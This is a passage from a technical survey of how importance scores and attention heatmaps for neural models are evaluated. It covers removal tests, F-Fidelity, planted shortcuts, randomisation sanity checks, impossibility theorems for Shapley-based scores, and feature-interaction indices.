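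Training models on texts with gaps can reverse a comparison between methods. The Anchors method looks for a few words that almost always produce the same prediction on their own. On a language-inference dataset with ordinary BERT models, its sufficiency score was 11.9 points, against 20.0 for LIME (lower is better). With models trained on texts with gaps, Anchors scored 31.0 and LIME scored 27.1. Anchors' lead on ordinary models seems to have come partly from the way those models react to unfamiliar texts.

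This approach suits developers who can decide how to train the model they will use. If a model is already in use, retraining it again produces a different model. As a compromise, Zheng and colleagues propose F-Fidelity, a test that fine-tunes a copy of the model once, on inputs with random gaps, and uses that copy to grade every scoring method. Because the gaps are random, as in EVAL-X, the copy can't learn a code from them.

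During the test, F-Fidelity removes a random part of the top-scored features, and never more of the input than the copy saw removed in fine-tuning. If $s$ of the $d$ features count as top-scored, the share of them to remove is

$$\alpha=\min\left(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta d}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the share the tester asked for and $\beta$ is the largest share of the input removed in fine-tuning. For a text of 100 words with 50 of them top-scored, $\alpha_0=0.5$ would mean removing 25 words. With $\beta=0.1$, the test removes only 10.

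To check the test, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to scores from an established method and looked at whether each test ranked the six versions from least to most noisy. The table gives some of the rank correlations, with signs adjusted so that 1 always means the correct order. R-Fidelity, an earlier test, also removes a random part of the top features but has no fine-tuning or cap.

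| Data and initial scores | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, SmoothGrad-Squared, top removed | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, Grad-CAM, top removed | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM, top removed | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler sensors, integrated gradients, top kept | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

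In the second row, plain removal and ROAR put the versions in almost exactly the wrong order, with the noisiest at or near the top. But plain removal's overall ranking was already perfect on sentences from film reviews with a recurrent classifier.

This check assumes that the initial scores were good and that noise makes them worse. It shows whether a test detects random errors in the scores, but not whether it would detect a method that is systematically wrong. The fine-tuned copy may also depend on different features than the original.

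### Redundant features and averages

Even when every input resembles the model's training data, a removal test can underrate redundant features, as leave-one-out does, because removing the top few may leave others that carry the same evidence. Images are especially redundant: Hooker and colleagues found 63.53 per cent accuracy with only a tenth of the pixels. They recommend testing at several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which occurs when the last of a set of redundant features is removed. F-Fidelity caps how much is removed, so it may never reach that drop.

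Keeping only the top features partly addresses redundancy, since a single damning phrase can be enough to preserve the model's prediction. But redundancy also makes this test less able to distinguish good rankings from bad ones. When Hooker and colleagues kept the top pixels and retrained, all the ranking methods produced similar accuracy.

Averages can also hide differences between texts. A mean comprehensiveness of 0.2 could come from a method that finds moderately important words in every text, or from one that scores 0.8 on a quarter of the texts and zero on the rest. ROAR can't distinguish the two, because it gives one accuracy for a whole set of explanations. Mylonas and colleagues found that the best way to combine attention weights can vary from text to text. When they looked for the combination that agreed best with human annotators on each text, averaging over the layers came first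 most often, but for only 36 per cent of the explanations.

Averaging over removal levels can also hide failures. In the first row of the table above, plain removal has a correlation of 0.68 when the results for all levels are combined, but a mean correlation of only 0.36 at single levels. Testers can reveal such failures by reporting each level separately, along with the share of texts on which the method beats removing the same number of words at random.

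### Scores chosen by the test that grades them

A method that someone has trained or selected with a removal test will tend to do well on that test. The clearest case is Optimus, the technique with which Mylonas and colleagues choose among 784 attention heatmaps for each prediction. It picks the heatmap with the highest value of a measure they call Ranked Faithful Truthfulness (RFT):

$$\text{RFT}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{v_i}{r_i}$$

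$S$ is the number of words, and $r_i$ is the rank of word $i$ by the size of its score. If the score is positive, $v_i$ is the fall in the predicted probability when the unknown-word marker replaces the word. If it is negative, $v_i$ is the rise. Mylonas and colleagues then used RFT to compare Optimus with other methods. Here are some of the results for BERT, along with agreement with words that people had marked:

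| | Average attention | One combination for all texts | Best combination for each text | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, RFT | 0.132 | 0.137 | 0.242 | 0.062 |
| Film reviews, agreement with people | 0.176 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.169 |
| HateXplain, RFT | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.528 | 0.487 |
| HateXplain, agreement with people | 0.366 | 0.374 | 0.369 | 0.391 |

Average attention is one of the 784 candidates, so picking the candidate with the highest RFT for each text can never score below average attention, whatever the heatmaps contain. On film reviews, this selection raises RFT by 83 per cent but agreement with human marks by only 7 per cent. On HateXplain, Optimus scores higher than integrated gradients on RFT but lower on agreement. These figures show that the large gain is specific to RFT, the measure used to choose the heatmaps. They don't show that the chosen heatmaps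 are bad, because human marks don't measure faithfulness. Mylonas and colleagues also prefer RFT to an older removal measure because it correlates better with human marks, so their case for RFT as a measure of faithfulness rests partly on plausibility.

A more basic difficulty is that Optimus searches for the attention heatmap that best matches scores it has already computed. To calculate RFT, it has to replace each word in turn and record the effect. Those effects are leave-one-out scores. No other scores can have a higher RFT, because leave-one-out scores rank the words with the largest effects highest and always have the right sign. In the three-token model, with renormalised deletion, the attention weights have an RFT of −0.05 and the leave-one-out scores have 0.10. The search took 132 seconds per film review, compared with 3.5 for integrated gradients.

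Even a random search can do well on a test if it uses that test to choose its answer. Hase and colleagues drew sets of words at random, measured the sufficiency of each set and kept the best, usually with a limit of 1,000 model runs. This search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On the language-inference dataset, the chosen words had a sufficiency of −1.5 points, which means the model was slightly more confident with a few words than with the whole text. When the same search ran on models trained with gaps in the text, sufficiency was 15.4. So part of the search's success on the ordinary models came from finding odd inputs that happened to produce high confidence.

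Hase and colleagues conclude that optimising explanations for these metrics is acceptable on models trained on inputs with gaps. This is reasonable if the reader wants to know which words are enough to preserve the prediction under that kind of removal, because the metrics measure exactly that. They don't show which words mattered in a broader sense.

The tests of AT2 are less circular because they used new texts, but they can't show that blocking attention was the right kind of removal to predict. ExpNet's evaluation has the same weakness that Mihaila criticises in deletion tests, because it uses marked words for both training and grading.

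An independent test of Optimus would need texts or a removal method that weren't used to choose the heatmap. The tester could choose a heatmap by replacing single words, then check whether its scores predict the effect of removing random groups of words in a different way, such as blocking attention. Leave-one-out scores should go through the same test, since they take no more computation. If Optimus uses a single combination of heads and layers, the tester can also choose it on some texts and test it on others. When one combination was chosen in advance and applied to later texts, the gain in RFT over average attention almost disappeared on film reviews but remained large on e-SNLI, where RFT rose from 0.246 to 0.453. A model with planted answers would provide a check that doesn't rely on removal.

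### How far the metrics agree

Removal metrics agree more often on large differences between methods than on small ones. In the ERASER results, comprehensiveness and sufficiency both rank gradients best on Evidence Inference and LIME best on the other six datasets. The four sets of scores (attention, gradients, LIME and random) form 42 pairs across the seven datasets, and the two metrics put 31 of them in the same order. Most of the disagreements are about whether attention is better than gradients or random scores, where the differences are often small.

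Two 2026 comparisons on newer models show a similar pattern. In Cunningham and Muça Cirone's comparison, contribution weights nearly always ranked first on both metrics. In Kang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the linear datamodeling score and the top-5 drop order 14 of the 15 pairs of methods the same way. The exception is AttnLRP and TAM, whose datamodeling scores are only 0.02 apart. Neither study set out to compare metrics, and each used the same kind of removal for both metrics, which made agreement more likely.

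Some disagreement between tests comes from inputs that are unfamiliar to the model. On the boiler data, Zheng and colleagues ranked the same six versions twice, once by removing the top features and once by keeping them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.27 with plain removal and 0.86 with F-Fidelity. On CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM, the rankings were nearly opposite with plain removal, with a correlation of −0.81, but the correlation was 0.60 with F-Fidelity. Agreement doesn't make a ranking correct, though, because two metrics that remove features in the same way can share an error.

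## Testing scores against known answers and controls

Two removal metrics can share an error because neither is checked against an independent record of what the model used. Researchers can create such a record by building the data themselves, so that they know which features determine the label. They can also test scores without a known answer by erasing what the model has learned, or retraining it from a different starting point, and checking how the scores change.

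### Sets in which only some items matter

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, tested attention on sets of 250 items. In their basic task, multiple-instance learning (MIL), a set is positive if it contains at least one positive item, and the training data label only whole sets. For example, a tissue slide is positive if at least one patch contains tumour. Two harder tasks involve two important kinds of item. A positive set contains both kinds in the AND task and exactly one kind in the XOR task.

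The items were random vectors of four numbers, handwritten digits from MNIST (with 3s and 9s as the important ones), or protein measurements from real breast tumour cells. The model encodes each item separately before the attention layer mixes them, so the blending of neighbours that undermines attention in recurrent classifiers can't occur.

Haab and colleagues measured success by the IAUC, the probability that a randomly chosen important item gets more attention than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Chance is 0.5, and a run counts as poor below 0.65. For each task, they took the five most accurate combinations of settings (such as network size and learning rate) and trained each one 100 times from different random starting points.

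| Data | Task | Mean IAUC | Poor single models | Poor groups of 20, one configuration | Poor groups of 20, several configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | MIL | 0.75 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Random vectors | AND | 0.59 | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Random vectors | XOR | 0.72 | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | MIL | 0.80 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | AND | 0.69 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
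| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Tumour cells | MIL | 0.76 | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tumour cells | AND | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tumour cells | XOR | 0.77 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

Attention usually carried information about which items mattered, though a mean IAUC of 0.75 still puts one in four pairs of important and unimportant items in the wrong order. Accuracy was a poor predictor of these failures. In seven of the nine tasks, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its IAUC was close to zero. For one configuration on the XOR task with digits, the IAUCs of the most accurate tenth of the runs were as much as 0.83 apart. Since the IAUC can't exceed 1, at least one of those accurate models scored 0.17 or less, so it usually gave unimportant items more attention than important ones.

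But a model can have a low IAUC even when its attention shows which items it relied on. In the MIL task, a model needs only one positive item to get the label right. Suppose it attends to a tenth of the positive items and treats the other positives like negatives. Its IAUC is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which counts as poor, although the heatmap may show exactly the items it used. This probably explains only some of the failures, because Haab and colleagues found that poor models spread their attention almost evenly over most items, except for a small minority that were not always positive.

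One remedy is to average the attention weights of several models. Averaging over groups of 20 models drawn from different configurations removed the poor results in seven of the nine tasks. Groups from a single configuration did less well, because some configurations kept failing. The averaged heatmap is useful to a biologist who wants to know which cells carry the signal. It is less useful to someone who has deployed one of the 20 models, since that model's own attention may be wrong.

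### One segment among nine

Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, use a task with a single right answer per input. In this task, selective dependence classification, each input is a mosaic of one foreground segment, which determines the label, and other background segments. A focus network scores every segment, a softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and a second network classifies the weighted sum. Pandey and colleagues count how often the foreground segment gets the highest score.

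In three small examples, each with nine segments per mosaic, the trained model was 100 per cent accurate but focused correctly only about 67 to 70 per cent of the time. In the first, the focus network scored a whole class of foreground segments below the background, and the classifier learned to recognise what was left. A perfect focus network existed, but training didn't find it. In the second, the focus network was too simple to separate foreground from background, and the classifier compensated. In the third, the classifier was powerful enough to work from a plain average of the segments, so the model could be accurate without a better focus network.

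Pandey and colleagues then compared several kinds of attention on two larger datasets. One consisted of mosaics of nine small photographs, with a car, plane or bird as the foreground, and the other consisted of points in two dimensions. Each table cell gives accuracy, then the share of mosaics with the correct focus.

| Attention | Photographs | Synthetic points |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% / 79.8% | 98.9% / 77.8% |
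| Softmax with a penalty for spread-out weights | 94.8% / 80.0% | 99.1% / 77.3% |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% / 91.4% | 98.6% / 77.1% |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% / 91.1% | 96.2% / 71.8% |
| Hard attention (one segment only) | 92.1% / 87.6% | 97.3% / 12.1% |
| Softmax, mixing hidden features | 95.1% / 86.2% | 99.7% / 87.0% |
| Spherical softmax, mixing hidden features | 95.1% / 91.3% | 99.8% / 89.1% |

Sparsemax and spherical softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the square of the raw score, improved focus by more than 11 points on the photographs. Neither helped on the synthetic data. Mixing the focus network's hidden features instead of the raw segments helped softmax on both datasets. Combining this change with spherical softmax gave the most consistent results.

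At least one of the two figures reported for hard attention on the synthetic data is probably wrong. Pandey and colleagues write that the classifier sees only the top-scored segment when it makes a prediction, and background segments contain no information about the label. With three classes and the right segment chosen 12.1 per cent of the time, accuracy could not exceed 33.3 + 12.1, or about 45 per cent.

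Pandey and colleagues know which segment determined each mosaic's label, but this isn't always the segment the model used. Every mosaic has a foreground segment, so a model that recognises two of the three classes can identify the third by elimination. The model that scored one class below the background may work this way. If so, replacing that class's foreground segment with another piece of background would not change the prediction, and the segment's low weight would correctly show that the model didn't rely on it.

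### Shortcuts planted in the data

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, designed their data to close this gap. They first weaken the link between the original features and the labels, keeping each label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. Without new information, no two-class model can then expect an accuracy above

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

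Next, Zhou and colleagues add a feature that depends on the new label. A model that clearly exceeds $p^*$ on new data must be using this feature. At $r=0.5$, nothing else in the input predicts the label. They also count every place where the feature could have appeared, because a model may rely on the absence of a watermark as much as on its presence.

In the text experiment, beer reviews got random labels, and every article became "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. A BiLSTM with attention reached over 97 per cent accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9 per cent of the words, got only 8.6 per cent of the attention. In most runs, they at best stood out from neighbouring words, and larger swings in attention elsewhere in the review obscured this difference. This is again probably because the hidden states spread evidence from the articles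 across other positions.

A second version tested whether useful articles received more attention than useless ones. Only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label, while those in the other half were decoys. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 per cent of the attention and the decoys received 12.6 per cent, averaged over 11 training runs.

Selectors trained with a predictor did much better without decoys. They found the articles almost perfectly, except for one model that tended to select the first few words of each review. With decoys, they still selected almost only articles, but some models chose decoys and missed useful articles.

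Zhou and colleagues ran similar tests on photographs of birds, with added watermarks, blur and other changes. None of the five scoring methods consistently put most of its total score on the changed area. Approximate Shapley values did best, with 69 per cent of the total on changed areas that covered 40 per cent of the image on average. They worked better on conspicuous watermarks than on faint ones, although people need most help with the faint ones.

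Sarpong and Commey describe a related protocol from Bastings and colleagues, who plant particular words as shortcuts, verify that the trained model uses them, and check whether scoring methods rank them near the top. The original labels stay informative, which is more realistic, but the result then depends on verifying that the model uses the planted words.

Failing such a test means that the model used the feature and the score missed it, so for models of this kind, a word's low score is not evidence that the model ignored the word. A pass shows that the score can find this type of shortcut in this type of model. Researchers should set the pass mark in advance so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. *AllotNet* (2026), which tests a model of choices about humanitarian aid on an artificial population, sets its main threshold before training. The recovered importance of seven criteria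 must have a rank correlation of at least 0.85 with the planted weights, and the top three criteria must match.

### Right answers taken from grammar or annotation

Some recent benchmarks for transformers use known answers that researchers did not plant. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) provides a dataset based on subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinets are old", the verb "are" agrees with "keys", so a good score should highlight "keys". But a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would also choose "are", and a faithful score for that model would highlight "cabinets". The grammatical answer is more reliable when the two nouns differ in number, because matching the nearest noun would then produce the wrong verb.

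*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 scoring methods on eight image classifiers, including vision transformers. One criterion is whether the heatmap falls on the labelled object. A classifier may recognise a boat partly by the water around it, so a faithful heatmap can score poorly on this criterion.

Comparisons with annotated objects also need a suitable baseline. Pandey and colleagues compared an image-captioning model's attention with boxes that annotators had drawn around objects. The average cosine similarity was 0.54, against 0.24 for maps that marked 20 of the 196 patches at random. But a map that marks more patches scores higher simply because it covers more of the image. Given the 0.24 for random maps, perfectly uniform attention would have scored about 0.75. The fair comparison is between the random maps and the model's own top 20 patches, which scored 0.43, above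 chance.

### Randomising the model or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed controls that don't require a known right answer. An edge detector can produce a convincing outline of a bird without using a classifier at all. To test whether a scoring method's heatmaps are also independent of the model, the researchers replace a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer from output to input, and compare the new heatmap with the original after each step. If the two are still alike once all the parameters are random, the heatmap can't be showing what the network learned.

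In their other control, they shuffle the training labels. They train a second network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, then compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A scoring method that produces the same heatmaps for both networks can't explain how the images relate to their correct labels.

On image classifiers, plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, barely changed when the parameters were randomized, and its heatmaps still covered most of the digit when the model had been trained on shuffled labels. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the heatmaps still looked much the same because both methods multiply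 by the input. A black pixel has the value zero, so it scores zero whatever the network has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test attention weights. An attention heatmap would always fail the first step of their parameter test, which randomizes the output layer, because attention weights do not depend on that layer. The heatmap can change only once the randomization reaches the attention layer or the encoder below it.

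### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a method fail the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a heatmap may reasonably highlight the digit for both a trained network and a random one. They built tasks in which only some of the image's content was relevant. In one, each image combined an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients each highlighted both objects for a random network and only the relevant one for the trained network, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method. The evidence is a set of example heatmaps, which is weaker than a measured difference, but it is enough to show that failing on one task doesn't mean a method will fail on all of them.

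The measure of similarity causes another problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two heatmaps patch by patch. It multiplies one factor for how close the average scores of two patches $A$ and $B$ are by another for how far their scores vary together. Apart from a small constant, the second factor is

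$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A,B)}{\text{var}(A)+\text{var}(B)}$$

Two heatmaps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is close to the minimum and they score extremely well on the test. The test therefore favours methods that produce noisy heatmaps, and gradients in deep networks are often noisy.

Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake in an image, no random layer above them can respond to it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the patch blank both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, an image classifier with residual connections, replacing the parameters of a single layer left many outputs strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful heatmap should then barely change. Single-layer tests of transformers should have the same problem, because transformers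 also have residual connections.

These objections help explain why the randomisation test and removal tests can disagree. When Binder and colleagues replaced the top-scored regions of images with blurred copies, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients, though it did worse under randomisation. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a method's scores respond to the model at all, not to rank the methods that pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising the model's parameters changed the scores of every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified, so the check excludes few methods of this kind.

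Failing a parameter randomisation test counts against the scores only if the randomisation changed the model's behaviour and the heatmap could plausibly have highlighted more than one part of the input. Passing shows that the scores depend on the model's parameters, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

### Retraining from other random starting points

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce equally accurate models with different heatmaps, as Wiegreffe and Pinter found for some of their datasets. A single run can therefore make attention look more reliable than it is. In an experiment with planted answers, Zhou and colleagues put the useful articles in the first half of each review, and their first model gave those articles nearly all of its attention. Over 11 runs, however, the articles' average share of attention was 15.9 per cent, with a standard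 deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

On ordinary data, scores can differ between seeds for two reasons. The models may have learned different rules, which can happen when several features carry the same evidence, and each heatmap may be right about its own model. Or the models may use the same features while the scores vary for unrelated reasons. The first explanation can't apply to the beer reviews, because every accurate model had to use the useful articles and the measured share covers all of them together. Without a planted answer, a tester can remove the same features from each model's input. If the predictions change in nearly the same way across seeds but the heatmaps differ, the second explanation is correct.

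Unstable scores from a single model can't support a general claim about the data or the task, such as which cells indicate a tumour. Stable scores don't have this problem, but they may still be wrong. For example, an edge detector gives the same picture for every seed, and so does a heatmap that shades every word equally.

### From a planted rule to an unknown one

The main weakness of planted answers is that real models rarely follow such simple rules. Pandey and colleagues call their task "cartoon-like" because real images seldom have one part that settles the label and other parts independent of it. A score that finds a planted watermark may miss a rule that combines many faint cues. Results also didn't carry over reliably between artificial tasks. Sparsemax improved focus with photographs but not with synthetic points, and attention failed in 5.3 per cent of models on one task with random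 vectors and in 69.3 per cent on another.

The usual reply is that a failure on an easy case is still informative. When attention gives the articles barely more weight than their share of the words, nobody can defend it by saying the model used something else. I find this a convincing argument against the general claim that attention shows what a model relies on. But attention might still pick out other kinds of features, since articles occur throughout a review and a rare, decisive word might stand out more.

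Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before interpreting the real model. The developer plants a known feature in the data, trains a model that must use it, and checks whether the planned scoring method finds it. The test is most informative when the planted feature resembles the shortcut the developer fears and the architecture and the rest of the data stay the same.

Keeping some of the original labels makes the test more realistic but the correct answer less exact. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values, treating the planted and original features as two groups, to calculate how much of a near-perfect model's accuracy must be credited to the planted feature. Its share is at least $1.5-r$, where $r$ is the fraction of labels that keep their original value. With random labels ($r=0.5$), the share is 100 per cent. With $r=0.8$, it can be anywhere from 70 to 100 per cent, so a score of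 75 per cent for the planted feature could be right or much too low.

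## What importance scores leave out of a model's reasoning

Even a scoring method that identifies every planted feature gives only one number per feature, and those numbers often can't show how the features work together. This is easiest to see in models so small that every score is exact.

### Different rules with the same scores

Suppose a model receives two features, each present (1) or absent (0). An AND model outputs 1 only if both are present, and an OR model outputs 1 if at least one is. We start from the baseline (0, 0) and add one feature at a time until we reach the input (1, 1). In the AND model, the first feature we add changes nothing and the second raises the output by 1. In the OR model, the first raises the output by 1 and the second changes nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each feature a Shapley value of ½ in both models.

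An AND model might approve a loan only if the applicant has both a steady income and a house that can serve as security, while an OR model requires only one of the two. Both models approve an applicant who has both, and their importance scores give the same explanation. If the applicant then sells the house, only the OR model still approves the loan.

Leave-one-out can distinguish the two models. Removing either feature lowers the AND model's output from 1 to 0 but leaves the OR model's output at 1. The OR model's scores are therefore both 0, even though its output depends on both features and falls to 0 when both are removed. The table also includes the averaging model from the first section and a model that outputs 1 when the two features match.

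| Model | Output at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Shapley value of each feature | Fall in output when either feature is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ½ | 1 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Average | 0, ½, ½, 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Match | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the match model, both Shapley values are zero even though removing either feature reverses the output. Each feature lowers the output when added first and raises it by the same amount when added second, so the two effects cancel.

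Using both measures together helps in some cases but not all. Consider a model with three features that outputs 1 unless exactly one of them is present. When all three are present, every feature scores zero on both measures, yet the output depends on all three. For a model with ten features that can each be present or absent, the two measures provide 20 numbers to summarize its behavior across 1,024 combinations.

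Some people treat a score of zero as proof of irrelevance. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a cancer-trial study whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. But a criterion would also score zero if it improved the result when a second criterion was absent and worsened it by the same amount when that criterion was present.

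### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem extends well beyond such toy models. Their main theorem covers scoring methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-based method) and integrated gradients have both properties.

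The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

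One feature is enough to show why the theorem holds. Let $t$ be an applicant's income, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant is at 1, and consider four credit models:

$$f_A=t,\qquad f_B=\min(4t,\,3-2t),\qquad f_C=\min(2t,\,1),\qquad f_D=\min(2t,\,2-2t)$$

Completeness requires the income score to equal $f(1)-f(0)$, which is 1 for models A, B and C and 0 for D. Yet a small raise would improve the applicant's result under A, worsen it under B and make no difference under C. Under D, a raise would worsen the result even though income scores zero. The score measures the total change in $f$ between the baseline and the applicant's income, so it doesn't show the applicant how $f$ changes near 1.

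Now suppose a user sees only the score and must decide whether the model's output rises or falls with income. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right across all the rising models, and sensitivity is the lowest chance across all the falling ones. For any rising behaviour and any falling behaviour near the input, there are two models with the same score. The user must respond to both in the same way, so if the user answers "falling" with probability $h$, specificity can be at most $1-h$ and sensitivity at most $h$. Therefore

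$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gets 0.5 on both, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off. The same is true of judging whether the output responds to a feature at all.

Because training might rarely produce these worst-case models, Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at finding which direction of change in a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

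The result on direction may be partly due to how the researchers used the scores. They took a score above a threshold as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. But in a linear model, SHAP gives a feature with coefficient $w$ and mean $\bar x$ the score $w(x-\bar x)$, which has the opposite sign to $w$ when $x$ is below the mean. Dividing the score by $x-\bar x$ would recover the direction exactly. This fits their finding that integrated gradients generally worked better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, because $x$ is then never below the baseline. The theorem still holds, because it covers every decision rule that uses the scores, including this division.

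The theorem doesn't cover attention weights, because they sum to 1 whatever the model outputs. They have no sign, so they can't show the direction of an input's effect either.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. If two columns of data are nearly identical, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A faithful ranking can therefore change when someone retrains the model, and a fixed ranking will be wrong for some models. The remaining option is to leave the two columns unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

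### Asking the model directly

The same questions are often easy to answer without scores. To find out whether a raise would help the applicant, a tester can increase the income slightly and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a simple version of this for detecting sensitivity. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and we want to detect any change of at least $\varepsilon$ as the feature rises by up to $\delta$. Testing $n$ random values never produces a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a guaranteed probability of

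$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs give a probability of 92 per cent. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For the ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers estimate that a probability above 90 per cent requires about 20,000 runs.

Direct queries are a good answer to the theorem if the user can state the question precisely. Four runs cover every possible input to a model with two on/off features, but nobody can run a model on every combination of words in a long document. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of heatmaps, arguing that users can't rely on explanation methods independently of the task. Direct queries also have the problem of unfamiliar inputs when the question involves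 deleting something.

### Scores for combinations of features

Another remedy is to score pairs and larger groups as well as single features. The Shapley interaction index, one of several that *SHAP-IQ* (2023) covers, measures how far the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects, averaged over the sets of other features that may be present:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr]$$

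For two features, the formula reduces to the bracketed term, which is +1 for AND, −1 for OR, 0 for the average and +2 for match, so all four models now have different scores. A positive value means the features contribute more together than separately, and a negative value means they partly duplicate each other.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit of interaction scores with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". When words are scored individually, "never" and "fails" both get positive scores, as if each were praise. But masking "never" turns the classifier's prediction negative. An interaction score can show that the two words have to be read together.

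Averaging can still hide an interaction. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives the example of a majority vote, in which every pair of features has a Shapley interaction score of zero. With three voters, any two form an AND model when the third is absent and an OR model when the third is present. Their interaction is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, which average to zero.

Interaction scores also depend on the choice of index. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that scores from the Shapley interaction index need not sum to the output. For AND, the scores ½, ½ and 1 sum to 2, although the output is 1. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) restores the sum by giving the two features 0 each and the pair 1. In the three-voter example, this index gives every pair ⅓, which hides that two votes duplicate each other once the third is present.

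The main obstacle to scoring interactions is the amount of computation required. A text with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. SPEX avoids testing them all by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It masks features in patterns based on error-correcting codes, which make it possible to identify the groups that caused the changes in output. This extends interaction scoring from about 20 features to about 1,000, but a text with 100 features still takes about 20,000 model runs.

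Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of features matters, its smaller subgroups usually do too, and they used decision trees to exploit this pattern. Their method predicted the model's output on masked texts 15 to 25 per cent better than scores for single features. It did less well in simulations without this pattern, which is also missing from the match model, whose features have no average effect of their own. The method also needed about 200 terms to describe the output well, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder for people to interpret than a score for each word.

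Even a short list of interactions leaves much open to interpretation. Kang, Butler and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. When asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that the combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but the interaction score shows only that the four words had a joint effect and doesn't reveal how the model used them.

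### Removing attention heads

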